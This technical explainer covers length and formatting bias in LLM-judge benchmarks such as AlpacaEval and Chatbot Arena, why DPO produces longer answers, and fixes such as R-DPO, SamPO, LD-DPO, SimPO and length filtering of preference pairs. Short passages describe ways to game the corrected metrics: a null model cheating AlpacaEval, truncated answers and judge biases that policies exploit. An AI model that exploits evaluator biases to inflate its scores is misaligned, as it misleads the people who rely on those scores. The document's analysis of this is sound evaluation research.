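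The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%. The correction is estimated entirely from the existing verdicts, without rewriting answers to a different length or asking the judge for new verdicts.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and ignores the instruction term. Before preference training, a model's answers are about as long as the baseline's, and the model wins 40% of comparisons. After training, its answers to 400 of 800 prompts are still as long as the baseline's, and it wins 42% of those comparisons. Its answers to the other 400 prompts are 200 tokens longer than the baseline's, and it wins 62%. Its raw win rate is therefore 52%, 12 points higher than before training.

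Half of the length differences are 0 tokens and half are 200, so their standard deviation is 100. The length feature is $\tanh(0) = 0$ on the first half and $\tanh(2) = 0.96$ on the second. To match the 42% win rate on the first half, the model term must be $\log(0.42/0.58) = -0.32$. The 62% win rate on the second half corresponds to $+0.49$, so the length term there must be 0.81, which makes $\phi$ about 0.84. With the length term set to zero, the predicted win rate is 42% on every prompt, and the 12-point lead shrinks to 2.

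This only works because the trained model sometimes wrote answers of ordinary length. If training had lengthened every answer by 150 to 250 tokens, the length differences would all be at least five standard deviations from zero, and the tanh would be almost exactly 1 on every prompt. The regression could not then separate the effect of length from the model's general advantage. Because Dubois and colleagues also penalise large values of $\phi$, the regression would attribute most of the combined effect to the model, and the correction would remove very little. Lengths on real prompts vary much more than this, but a training run that lengthens nearly every answer comes closer to this case.

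### Verbosity prompts and human rankings

Dubois and colleagues repeated the test on six models with concise and verbose instructions. The table gives each model's win rate with the standard prompt and the range of its win rates (highest minus lowest) across the concise, standard and verbose prompts.

| Model | Raw win rate | Raw range | Length-controlled win rate | Length-controlled range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
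| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 41.4 | 50.0 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 | 10.9 | 23.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 | 13.8 | 30.2 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 15.2 | 25.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 | 5.4 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.6 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 2.3 |

Their summary measure, the standard deviation across the three prompts relative to the model's score, fell from 25% to 10%. In percentage points, the range across prompts shrank greatly for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, but only from 14 to 12 points for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and it grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca 7B. Some of the remaining variation could be legitimate, since a model that tries to be concise may leave out something useful.

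The correction also reversed some comparisons on the leaderboard. A Mistral model that Snorkel had trained with DPO, using the best of 16 samples, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. Its answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, while Claude's were about a third shorter. After the correction, Claude led 40.4% to 30.0%. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which most of the alignment methods tested raised the raw win rate but many of them lowered the length-controlled one.

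To check the scores against human judgement, Dubois and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the length correction raised the rank correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this increase is moderate, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.07. Arena voters may have a length bias too, and the Arena ranking used here wasn't corrected for it. The higher correlation therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo gave length more weight than human voters do, but it doesn't show how much weight length deserves.

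The correction created a new way to cheat, which Dubois and colleagues tested. They kept GPT-4's answers where they were much better than the baseline's and similar in length, and truncated the rest to a few characters. An unpenalised regression attributes the resulting losses to length and predicts that the model would win often at equal length. The correction therefore raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising $\phi$ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates on prompts where the model's answer is longer and where it is shorter, was much easier to exploit. The same trick added 40.8 points to it.

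### When the extra length is useful

The correction removes the whole effect of length on the verdict, even when the extra length is useful. If the 200 extra tokens in the invented example had supplied missing facts, the correction would have removed credit for a real improvement.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* attributes most of the advantage of longer answers to the information they contain. It also introduced AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length, as *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes. This replaces the regression's estimate with actual verdicts on answers of similar length. But it can't show whether a 500-word answer should have been 100 words, because the reference will also be about 500 words long.

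An answer may have no right length unless the user gives one. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which a few sentences or several pages could satisfy. Its version of AlpacaEval adds a word limit to each prompt, based on the shortest answer from three strong models, and any answer over the limit automatically loses. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49.3% of prompts and won 29.2% of comparisons, while Llama 3 70B broke it on 10.2% and won 38.5%. Padding an answer beyond the limit can't help it win, but the score now measures whether answers stay within the limit as well as how good they are.

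### Formatting and other kinds of style

A length correction leaves out headings, lists and bold text, which can also influence a verdict. LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added all of these to the Bradley-Terry model behind its ranking in 2024. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the probability that answer A beats answer B is

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big),$$

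where the $\beta$ terms are the strengths of the two models, each $z_k$ is a normalised difference in one style feature, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on the vote. The four features are the number of tokens, headers, bold elements and lists. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two counts, so 40 tokens against 20 is a large difference and 520 against 500 is a tiny one. AlpacaEval's formula treats both pairs the same.

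Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. These were human votes, so people share the preference for length seen in automatic judges. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists.

Formatting still mattered for individual models. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th. With both controls, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. Explaining the reasoning may make an answer both longer and more accurate, and the regression would attribute some of that accuracy to length.

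Evaluators have kept adding factors to control for. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also controls for loading time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site stopped using style control by default on its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026 it added corrections for two biases in votes collected during ongoing chats, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the earlier replies. So a correction that works for one kind of conversation may need changes for another.

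### Length and style bias in newer judges

Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether newer judges still prefer long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every judge.

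These values are hard to interpret. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.02 in either direction, so 21 values this close to zero are surprising and may be due to how the study calculated them. If the better answers in MT-Bench also tend to be longer, even an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of judging instructions.

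Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, varied length directly by pairing 50 answers with padded versions about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. With 50 pairs, the true scores for the last two could easily be zero. Norman and colleagues also tested all five models and found no meaningful length effect in any of them. Soumik's design tests length bias better because it tries to hold the content fixed, but the study is small, has a single author and doesn't cover the 2026 models.

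Formatting had an even larger effect. When shown the same content with markdown formatting and as plain prose, four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while the fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. To check whether the formatting made the answers easier to read, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

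Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. The judges' preferences didn't correlate with direct measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following. A length-controlled win rate from such a judge could be free of length bias and still be a poor measure of whether the answers are correct.

### When the corrected score becomes a target

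Once a corrected win rate is published, developers can optimise for that too. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant answer to every instruction, could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, when the best verified model had 57.5%. The null model's raw win rate was 76.9%, and the length correction raised it because the constant answer was short.

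Most optimisation against a benchmark is less blatant. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that a reward model developed a significant formatting bias when less than 1% of its training data was biased, and that language models can exploit such biases on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 entry on the Arena turned out to be a special version. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made clear this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

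### Controls for a claimed training gain

A claim that a new training method improves answers needs a comparison at equal length. Developers can report the average lengths and both win rates, and check the result on pairs whose lengths nearly match. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes such a check on published AlpacaEval claims, using answers within 25% of the baseline's length and, separately, a logistic adjustment. In at least one case, the winning model depended on the judge and the adjustment method. Small test sets make the ranking even less reliable, and *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) puts the minimum for a length-controlled win rate at about 400 items per comparison.

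Comparing scores at equal length can also change what developers can claim about a method. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) compares a length-control method with training on quality alone, which produced much longer answers. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard-v2, the length-controlled scores were 17.3 and 16.6, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. The new method therefore kept about the same quality with shorter answers, which is useful, but the scores don't show that its answers were better.

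The judge should be unrelated to the training reward, so it should not be the reward model or the model that labelled the preference pairs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also recommends a judge from a different model family than the system under evaluation. A different family may not be enough, since Soumik found a preference for length in judges from both Google and Meta. Developers can use padded pairs like Soumik's to check for a shared bias before the comparison starts, and should also test the judge on the trained policy's own outputs.

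The test has to look for a bias toward short answers as well as long ones. In the mathematics test by Fein and colleagues, one newer reward model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, was 81.2% accurate when the correct answer was concise but only 56.2% accurate when it was wordy. If the judge had the same bias, training against this reward model could make answers too short and still raise the win rate.

Developers also need to repeat the training with several random seeds, because resampling the test prompts doesn't capture the variation between runs. Suppose two methods are equally good and each method's win rate varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a 3-point lead could easily arise by chance. With five runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 1.3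 points.

Finally, both methods need equal tuning. If developers try 20 settings of their new method, and the scores differ only by random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3.7 points above average. This looks like an improvement over a baseline that they ran only once. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a similar problem on Chatbot Arena, where some companies tested models privately and reported scores selectively. Developers can avoid this bias by giving the baseline the same number of trials, including trials of the KL coefficient and the stopping point, and by choosing the best settings on prompts that aren't in the final comparison.

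## Why DPO produces answers longer than its training data

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO's answers end up about twice as long as the chosen responses in its training data. The feedback loop that drove length up under PPO can't explain this growth, because DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs.

### Slightly longer labels, much longer answers

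The study used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and two public datasets with human labels. HH is Anthropic's set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR is a set of summaries of Reddit posts. On HH, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. On TL;DR, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The labellers therefore leaned towards longer responses, but the chosen ones were only 5% to 8% longer.

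Park and colleagues ran DPO with $\beta$ set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and sampled 256 answers from each model. The answers were about twice as long as the training responses, well outside their usual range. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers, as expected, because they let the policy move further from the reference model. On HH with $\beta = 0.1$, the answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch.

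In ordinary RLHF, a reward model can give inaccurate scores to text unlike its training data. Park and colleagues suspected that DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, has the same weakness. They computed this reward for the dataset's responses and for the trained policy's own answers. It had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's answers.

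Some of that difference would appear even in a policy with no preference for length. On text sampled from the policy, the expected value of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the total tends to rise with every token. The output lengths are more direct evidence that DPO extrapolates beyond its data.

### How the loss adds up tokens

A response's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum too:

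$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that this sum makes DPO depend on length even apart from any bias in the labels.

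Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and training has raised the log probability of every token in both by 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward is $0.1 \times 300 \times 0.02 = 0.6$ for the longer response and 0.4 for the shorter one. The margin $\Delta$ is 0.2, so the predicted preference for the longer response is 55%, although training has changed every token's log probability by the same amount. If the shorter response were the chosen one, the margin would be −0.2 and the predicted preference for it would be 45%.

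It is less obvious why this should make the policy write more. Lu and colleagues argue that DPO overestimates the rewards of long chosen responses, so these responses contribute more to the gradient. But DPO multiplies each pair's update by $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which shrinks as the margin grows. In the example, this weight is 0.45 when the longer response is chosen and 0.55 when the shorter one is. If training had instead lowered every token's log probability by 0.02, the longer response would have the lower reward.

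Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) give a different argument in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They differentiate the loss with respect to each response's probability and find that the size of the derivative is inversely proportional to that probability. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so a long chosen response seems to get a much stronger push. However, this difference disappears in the updates to the model's parameters, because the gradient of a probability $\pi$ with respect to the parameters is $\pi \nabla \log \pi$, and the factor of $\pi$ cancels the inverse proportionality. The updates push up the chosen log probability and push down the rejected one with equal weight, whatever their lengths.

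The remaining factor is the number of tokens that each push acts on. A 300-token response contains 299 points where it could have ended but continued, and a 200-token response contains 199. When the longer one is chosen, DPO encourages continuing at 299 points and discourages it at 199. When the shorter one is chosen, the balance reverses. Over a dataset with no length bias, these effects should roughly cancel. If chosen responses are slightly longer on average, as on HH, the net push is plausibly towards longer answers. On this account, the bias comes from the labels, and summing over tokens need not add any.

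### Charging for each token

Park and colleagues' remedy, length-regularised DPO (R-DPO), starts from the usual RLHF objective and charges the policy $\alpha$ points for every token:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha |y|\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This is the original problem with $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ in place of the reward, so the exact solution has the same form as before:

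$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \alpha|y|}{\beta}\right).$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) + \alpha |y|.$$

In the preference loss $Z(x)$ cancels, as it did for DPO, but the length terms remain:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\Delta + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)\Big],$$

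where $\Delta$ is the ordinary DPO margin.

The length penalty has a plus sign because it accounts for part of the labeller's preference, which leaves the policy less to learn from the pair. At the start of training, when $\Delta = 0$, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer gets a weight of $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, and a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter gets 0.73. In the earlier padding example, where each extra token added 0.01 points, the same $\alpha$ would cancel the bias exactly.

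The regularised models wrote answers only slightly longer than the starting model's. With GPT-4 as the judge and the same $\beta$, their win rates were a little higher than ordinary DPO's on HH and a little lower on TL;DR, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Park and colleagues found that regularised models with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.5$, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. With 256 prompts, sampling error is about six points either way, so it is unlikely to explain differences this large. The regularised models had also moved further from the reference model, so penalising each token seems to be a better way to keep answers short than strengthening the KL penalty. The comparison doesn't show that R-DPO writes better answers than ordinary DPO at its best setting.

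### Counting the tokens differently

Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, randomly draws as many tokens from each response as the shorter one contains and sums the implicit reward over only those tokens. In the example, it draws 200 of the 300 tokens from the longer response and uses all 200 from the shorter one, so both have the same implicit reward.

Liu, Bai and colleagues keep all the tokens but give less weight to the excess. Their method, LD-DPO, counts the longer response in full up to the length of the shorter one, and multiplies the log probability of each later token by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

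$$\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le \ell} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \alpha \sum_{t > \ell} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\ell$ is the shorter length. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\alpha = 0$ ignores everything after the shorter length. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and the same discount on the reference model, the 300-token response counts as 250 tokens.

A developer can also divide each sum by the length of the response, which gives length-normalised DPO. The table applies all these rules to the example, in which training has raised every token's log probability by 0.02. The last row uses $\beta = 5$, a common choice when using averages instead of sums, and the other rows use $\beta = 0.1$.

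| Loss | Reward of the 300-token response | Reward of the 200-token response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| SamPO | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| LD-DPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 0.1 | 0.1 |

R-DPO isn't in the table because it leaves the two rewards at 0.6 and 0.4 and adds its length term afterwards.

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced in *SimPO*, also takes an average, but it drops the reference model. Its loss is

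$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen response should lead. Meng and colleagues chose this form because a language model generates text roughly by maximising the average log probability of its tokens. DPO's reward can rank two responses differently. Among the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, almost half had a chosen response with a lower average log probability than the rejected one.

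A loss without a reference model needs to average the log probability over the response's tokens. A longer response nearly always has a lower total log probability, so a loss based on totals forces the policy to inflate the probability of long chosen responses. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral 7B model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text.

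This problem affects DPO less because the reference model's log probability also falls with length, so taking the ratio of the two models' probabilities cancels much of the effect. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between average log probability and length was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. But this correlation doesn't predict the length of a model's own answers. Meng and colleagues note that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

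### Biased labels or a length-sensitive loss

Developers should correct or filter the preference pairs if the labels cause the extra length, or change how the loss counts tokens if the loss does. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to change either the labels or the loss and keep the other fixed.

Lu and colleagues did this with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. They took 27,000 pairs in which the chosen response was longer than the rejected one and another 27,000 in which it was shorter. They then trained Tulu 2 13B, an open model, on each subset with DPO and with SamPO. The table shows the average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The starting model scored 49.7.

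| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

When trained only on pairs whose chosen response was the shorter one, DPO's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, collapsed to 6.0, while SamPO scored 33.9. Both runs used the same labels, so the loss affects how much damage a length pattern can do. "Shorter is better" is a perfect rule in this subset, although Lu and colleagues say the subset erases length as a feature, and DPO may simply have learned that rule too well. The scores also measure accuracy, not length, so they can't show how much of DPO's usual verbosity comes from its sum over tokens.

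Output lengths give a rough estimate of how much of the lengthening comes from unequal token counts. Training Tulu 2 on all of UltraFeedback lengthened its AlpacaEval answers from 262 tokens to 372 with DPO and to 339 with SamPO, so equalising the token counts removed 30% of the added length. Liu, Bai and colleagues also tested SamPO on three other models, each from two starting points, and the output lengths imply that it removed between 9% and 59% of the added length. In most of these runs, a large part of the lengthening remained even though SamPO's loss counts the same number of tokens from both responses.

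Lu and colleagues also tried averaging over tokens and multiplying the result by the mean length of the two responses. In the worked example this equalises the two rewards just as SamPO does, but Tulu 2's answers averaged only 283 tokens. The length-controlled win rate was also lower, at 14.5% compared with SamPO's 17.6%. The totals are therefore not the only way a loss can change answer length. Averaging gives each token of a short response more weight than each token of a long one, while SamPO weights all the tokens it samples equally.

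An ablation of LD-DPO shows that rejected responses also contribute to verbosity, which Liu, Bai and colleagues had expected to come mainly from long chosen responses. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, ordinary DPO's answers averaged 393 tokens. Discounting the excess tokens only in chosen responses cut the average to 352, discounting them only in rejected responses cut it to 351, and doing both cut it to 308. The best $\alpha$ for this model was 0.5. Ignoring the excess completely did worse, which suggests that the later tokens also contain useful information about quality.

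There is equally good evidence that the labels cause the extra length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) relabelled the same responses in two ways, once with GPT-4o as the judge and once with a rule based on the size of the model that wrote each response. After DPO, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the model trained on the rule's labels.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) tested a bias that has little to do with the number of tokens. The researchers signed every response with a first name that signalled gender and race, and simulated annotators who favoured some of the names. The average bias was about one point of reward, enough to make an annotator pick the favoured name in 73% of otherwise equal pairs. DPO raised the probability of the favoured kind of signature from 50% to 96%. DPO can therefore turn a moderate bias in the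 labels into a very strong one in the policy, even when a sum over tokens can hardly explain the increase.

Their method estimates the bias during training by adding a term $\theta(\delta_w - \delta_l)$ to the DPO margin, where $\delta$ records whether a response has the attribute and $\theta$ is learned along with the policy. R-DPO's length term has the same form, but the developer chooses its coefficient in advance. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified human annotators, Ferrara and colleagues counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the one it was paired with. Correcting for this bias removed about half of DPO's lengthening with no loss in judged quality. The correction left the sum over tokens unchanged.

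These percentages come from different models and datasets, so adding them up wouldn't show how much each cause contributes. A cleaner test would be to train models with ordinary DPO and SamPO on length-balanced pairs and measure the length of their answers. If DPO's answers still grew longer and SamPO's didn't, DPO's loss function would be the cause.

Even a perfect experiment wouldn't settle how strongly the policy should learn to favor longer answers. Ferrara and colleagues prove that annotators' votes can be used to infer how their biases differ, but not the average level of those biases. If everyone prefers longer responses, the data look the same whether the annotators share a bias or longer responses are really better. Developers have to decide which it is, either by choosing R-DPO's $\alpha$ or by accepting BA-DPO's default, which keeps the reference model's rate of long answers.

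### How tuning changes the ranking

The SimPO, SamPO and LD-DPO papers all tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval. The table shows each paper's length-controlled win rates.

| Method | SimPO paper | SamPO paper | LD-DPO paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 22.9 | 38.3 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 23.2 | 40.2 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 | 27.4 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 31.3 | 39.1 |
| SamPO | | 32.0 | 40.8 |
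| LD-DPO | | | 44.0 |

Each paper's own method came first. Scores aren't directly comparable across columns, because LD-DPO's evaluation used a different version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and Meng and colleagues trained on new responses from the starting model. But the order of the methods also differs between papers. SimPO beat DPO by 4.4 points in one paper and 8.1 in another, and lost to it by 1.1 in the third.

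Tuning explains some of this. Liu, Bai and colleagues tried ten values of $\alpha$ for LD-DPO but list a single setting each for R-DPO and SimPO. They also studied the effect of $\alpha$ on the same benchmarks they used for the comparison, which favours their method. Meng and colleagues say they tuned every baseline thoroughly. Across their four setups, R-DPO scored from 0.6 points below DPO to 2.3 points above it, while SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points.

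The training data can matter as much as the loss. Lu and colleagues found that Meng and colleagues' released SimPO model reached 43.4%, 12 points above the SimPO model they trained themselves on the original UltraFeedback pairs. But the released model averaged 60.5 on the five accuracy benchmarks, slightly below the starting model and 3.5 points below the model Lu and colleagues trained.

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied how tuning affects DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO. They used each method to train Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on a dataset about safety and helpfulness, trying many combinations of settings over about 86,000 GPU hours. They then scored the models' answers to HH prompts with an older reward model. The next table compares the best run of each method.

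| | DPO | Length-normalised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, relative to DPO | | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Average length | 120 tokens | 101 tokens | 92 tokens |
| KL divergence, relative to DPO | | −26% | −21% |

The methods' best scores were almost the same, and the versions with averaging gave shorter answers. SimPO's small lead may be partly due to the search, which covered 24 combinations of SimPO's parameters but only five values of $\beta$ for DPO.

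The gap widened with worse settings. DPO won 47.5% of comparisons against SimPO when both used their best run, and 44.3% when both used a run at the 75th percentile. Many DPO runs failed to improve on the starting model. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore recommend SimPO to developers who can run only a few trials. The length advantage also shrank with worse settings. Among the top quarter of runs, length-normalised DPO produced more very long answers than ordinary DPO. The study covers one model and cut off every answer at 256 tokens, so it did not test longer responses.

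Averaging also changes the meaning of $\beta$, so a comparison that doesn't retune $\beta$ is especially misleading. Ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies each token's log ratio by 0.1. Length-normalised DPO with $\beta = 5$ multiplies each token's log ratio in a 250-token response by only 0.02, and would need $\beta = 25$ to match. A developer who switches to averages without adjusting $\beta$ to compensate also changes how far the policy can drift from the reference model.

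### Tests since 2025

Some developers now run DPO on per-token average log-probabilities by default. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses this loss with $\beta = 5$ to stop the margin from growing with the number of tokens. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, uses the same loss and mostly the same $\beta$, but it also calls the ordinary DPO objective "inherently length-normalized". Meng and colleagues' correlations support a weaker version of that claim, since the reference model removed only part of the length effect.

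Newer experiments don't show a general advantage for averaging. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) introduces a loss that weights some tokens more than others. Adding length normalisation to this loss significantly lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. According to the paper, normalising effectively reduces $\beta$.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares DPO with 19 of its variants on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five random seeds. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 38.2% against DPO's 49.8%. Lu and colleagues found a similar drop in 2024, when SimPO lowered Tulu 2's GSM8K score from 40.6 to 29.6. Both results are compatible with SimPO's gains in chat, but a developer who chose it from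 AlpacaEval scores alone could miss a large loss in mathematics.

Correcting for length can also make answers too short. With Pythia 2.8B on HH, Lu and colleagues found that SimPO's answers averaged only 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO and 113 for SamPO. SimPO answered only "Sure!" where the preferred response offered to give the user some links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, so the problem didn't show up in the win rate on HH. On TL;DR, where SimPO's summaries were also very short, its win rate was only 33%.

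SamPO produced even shorter answers in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), where researchers used it to train a model to answer questions about long texts. The model's outputs shrank to two words, the word "Answer" and the answer itself. The researchers suggest that sampling tokens weakens the push against long rejected responses, so the policy gains nothing by giving reasons and settles on the shortest valid format. They haven't tested this explanation, and they ran SamPO with only one seed and a learning rate that they hadn't tuned for it. Even without explanations, the SamPO model answered the questions better than the ordinary DPO model, scoring 57.3 compared with 54.6.

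## Filtering preference pairs by length: ChatGLM and Olmo 3

Developers can also change the preference pairs instead of the training loss. Filtering pairs by length is easy and works with any loss, but the filtering rule affects which comparisons remain in the data.

### Four kinds of length rule

A developer can filter preference pairs by capping the length of the chosen response, capping the difference in length between the two responses, or using length balancing. These three rules only decide which pairs to keep. A developer can also state a length limit in the prompt and make any answer that exceeds it the rejected response, which can change the winner of a pair.

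The table applies the first three rules to six invented pairs, with lengths in tokens. The caps are 400 tokens for the chosen response and 100 tokens for the difference in length. The last column balances pairs within 50-token ranges of length difference.

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Cap on chosen | Cap on difference | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 100 | +20 | kept | kept | dropped |
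| B | 300 | 180 | +120 | kept | dropped | kept |
| C | 450 | 200 | +250 | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| D | 90 | 110 | −20 | kept | kept | kept |
| E | 520 | 480 | +40 | dropped | kept | kept |
| F | 150 | 290 | −140 | kept | dropped | kept |
| Mean difference | | | +45 | −5 | +13 | 0 |

The cap on the chosen response's length drops pair E, where both answers are long and the chosen one is only slightly longer. The task in pair E may need 500 tokens. The same cap keeps pair B, which trains the policy to prefer an answer 120 tokens longer.

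The cap on the difference handles both of these pairs better, but two of the three surviving pairs still favour the longer response, because the cap limits the size of the differences without balancing their direction. It also drops pair F, which would have taught the policy that a much shorter answer can be better. A one-sided cap, applied only when the chosen response is longer, would keep F and bring the mean difference to −25.

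For balancing, pairs A, D and E fall in the same range of length differences. The preferred response is the longer one in A and E and the shorter one in D, so the developer drops A or E at random (here A). The developer keeps B and F, which offset each other, and drops C, which has no counterpart. Narrower ranges match the length differences more closely but leave more pairs without a counterpart. With ranges 10 tokens wide, only A and D would remain.

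### Balancing the data for ChatGLM's reward model

In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) describe the preference training behind ChatGLM, a chat service from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They trained their reward model on 221,866 human comparisons, with responses averaging 268 tokens. They worried that people's preference for long, well-structured responses would lead the reward model to overlook the content.

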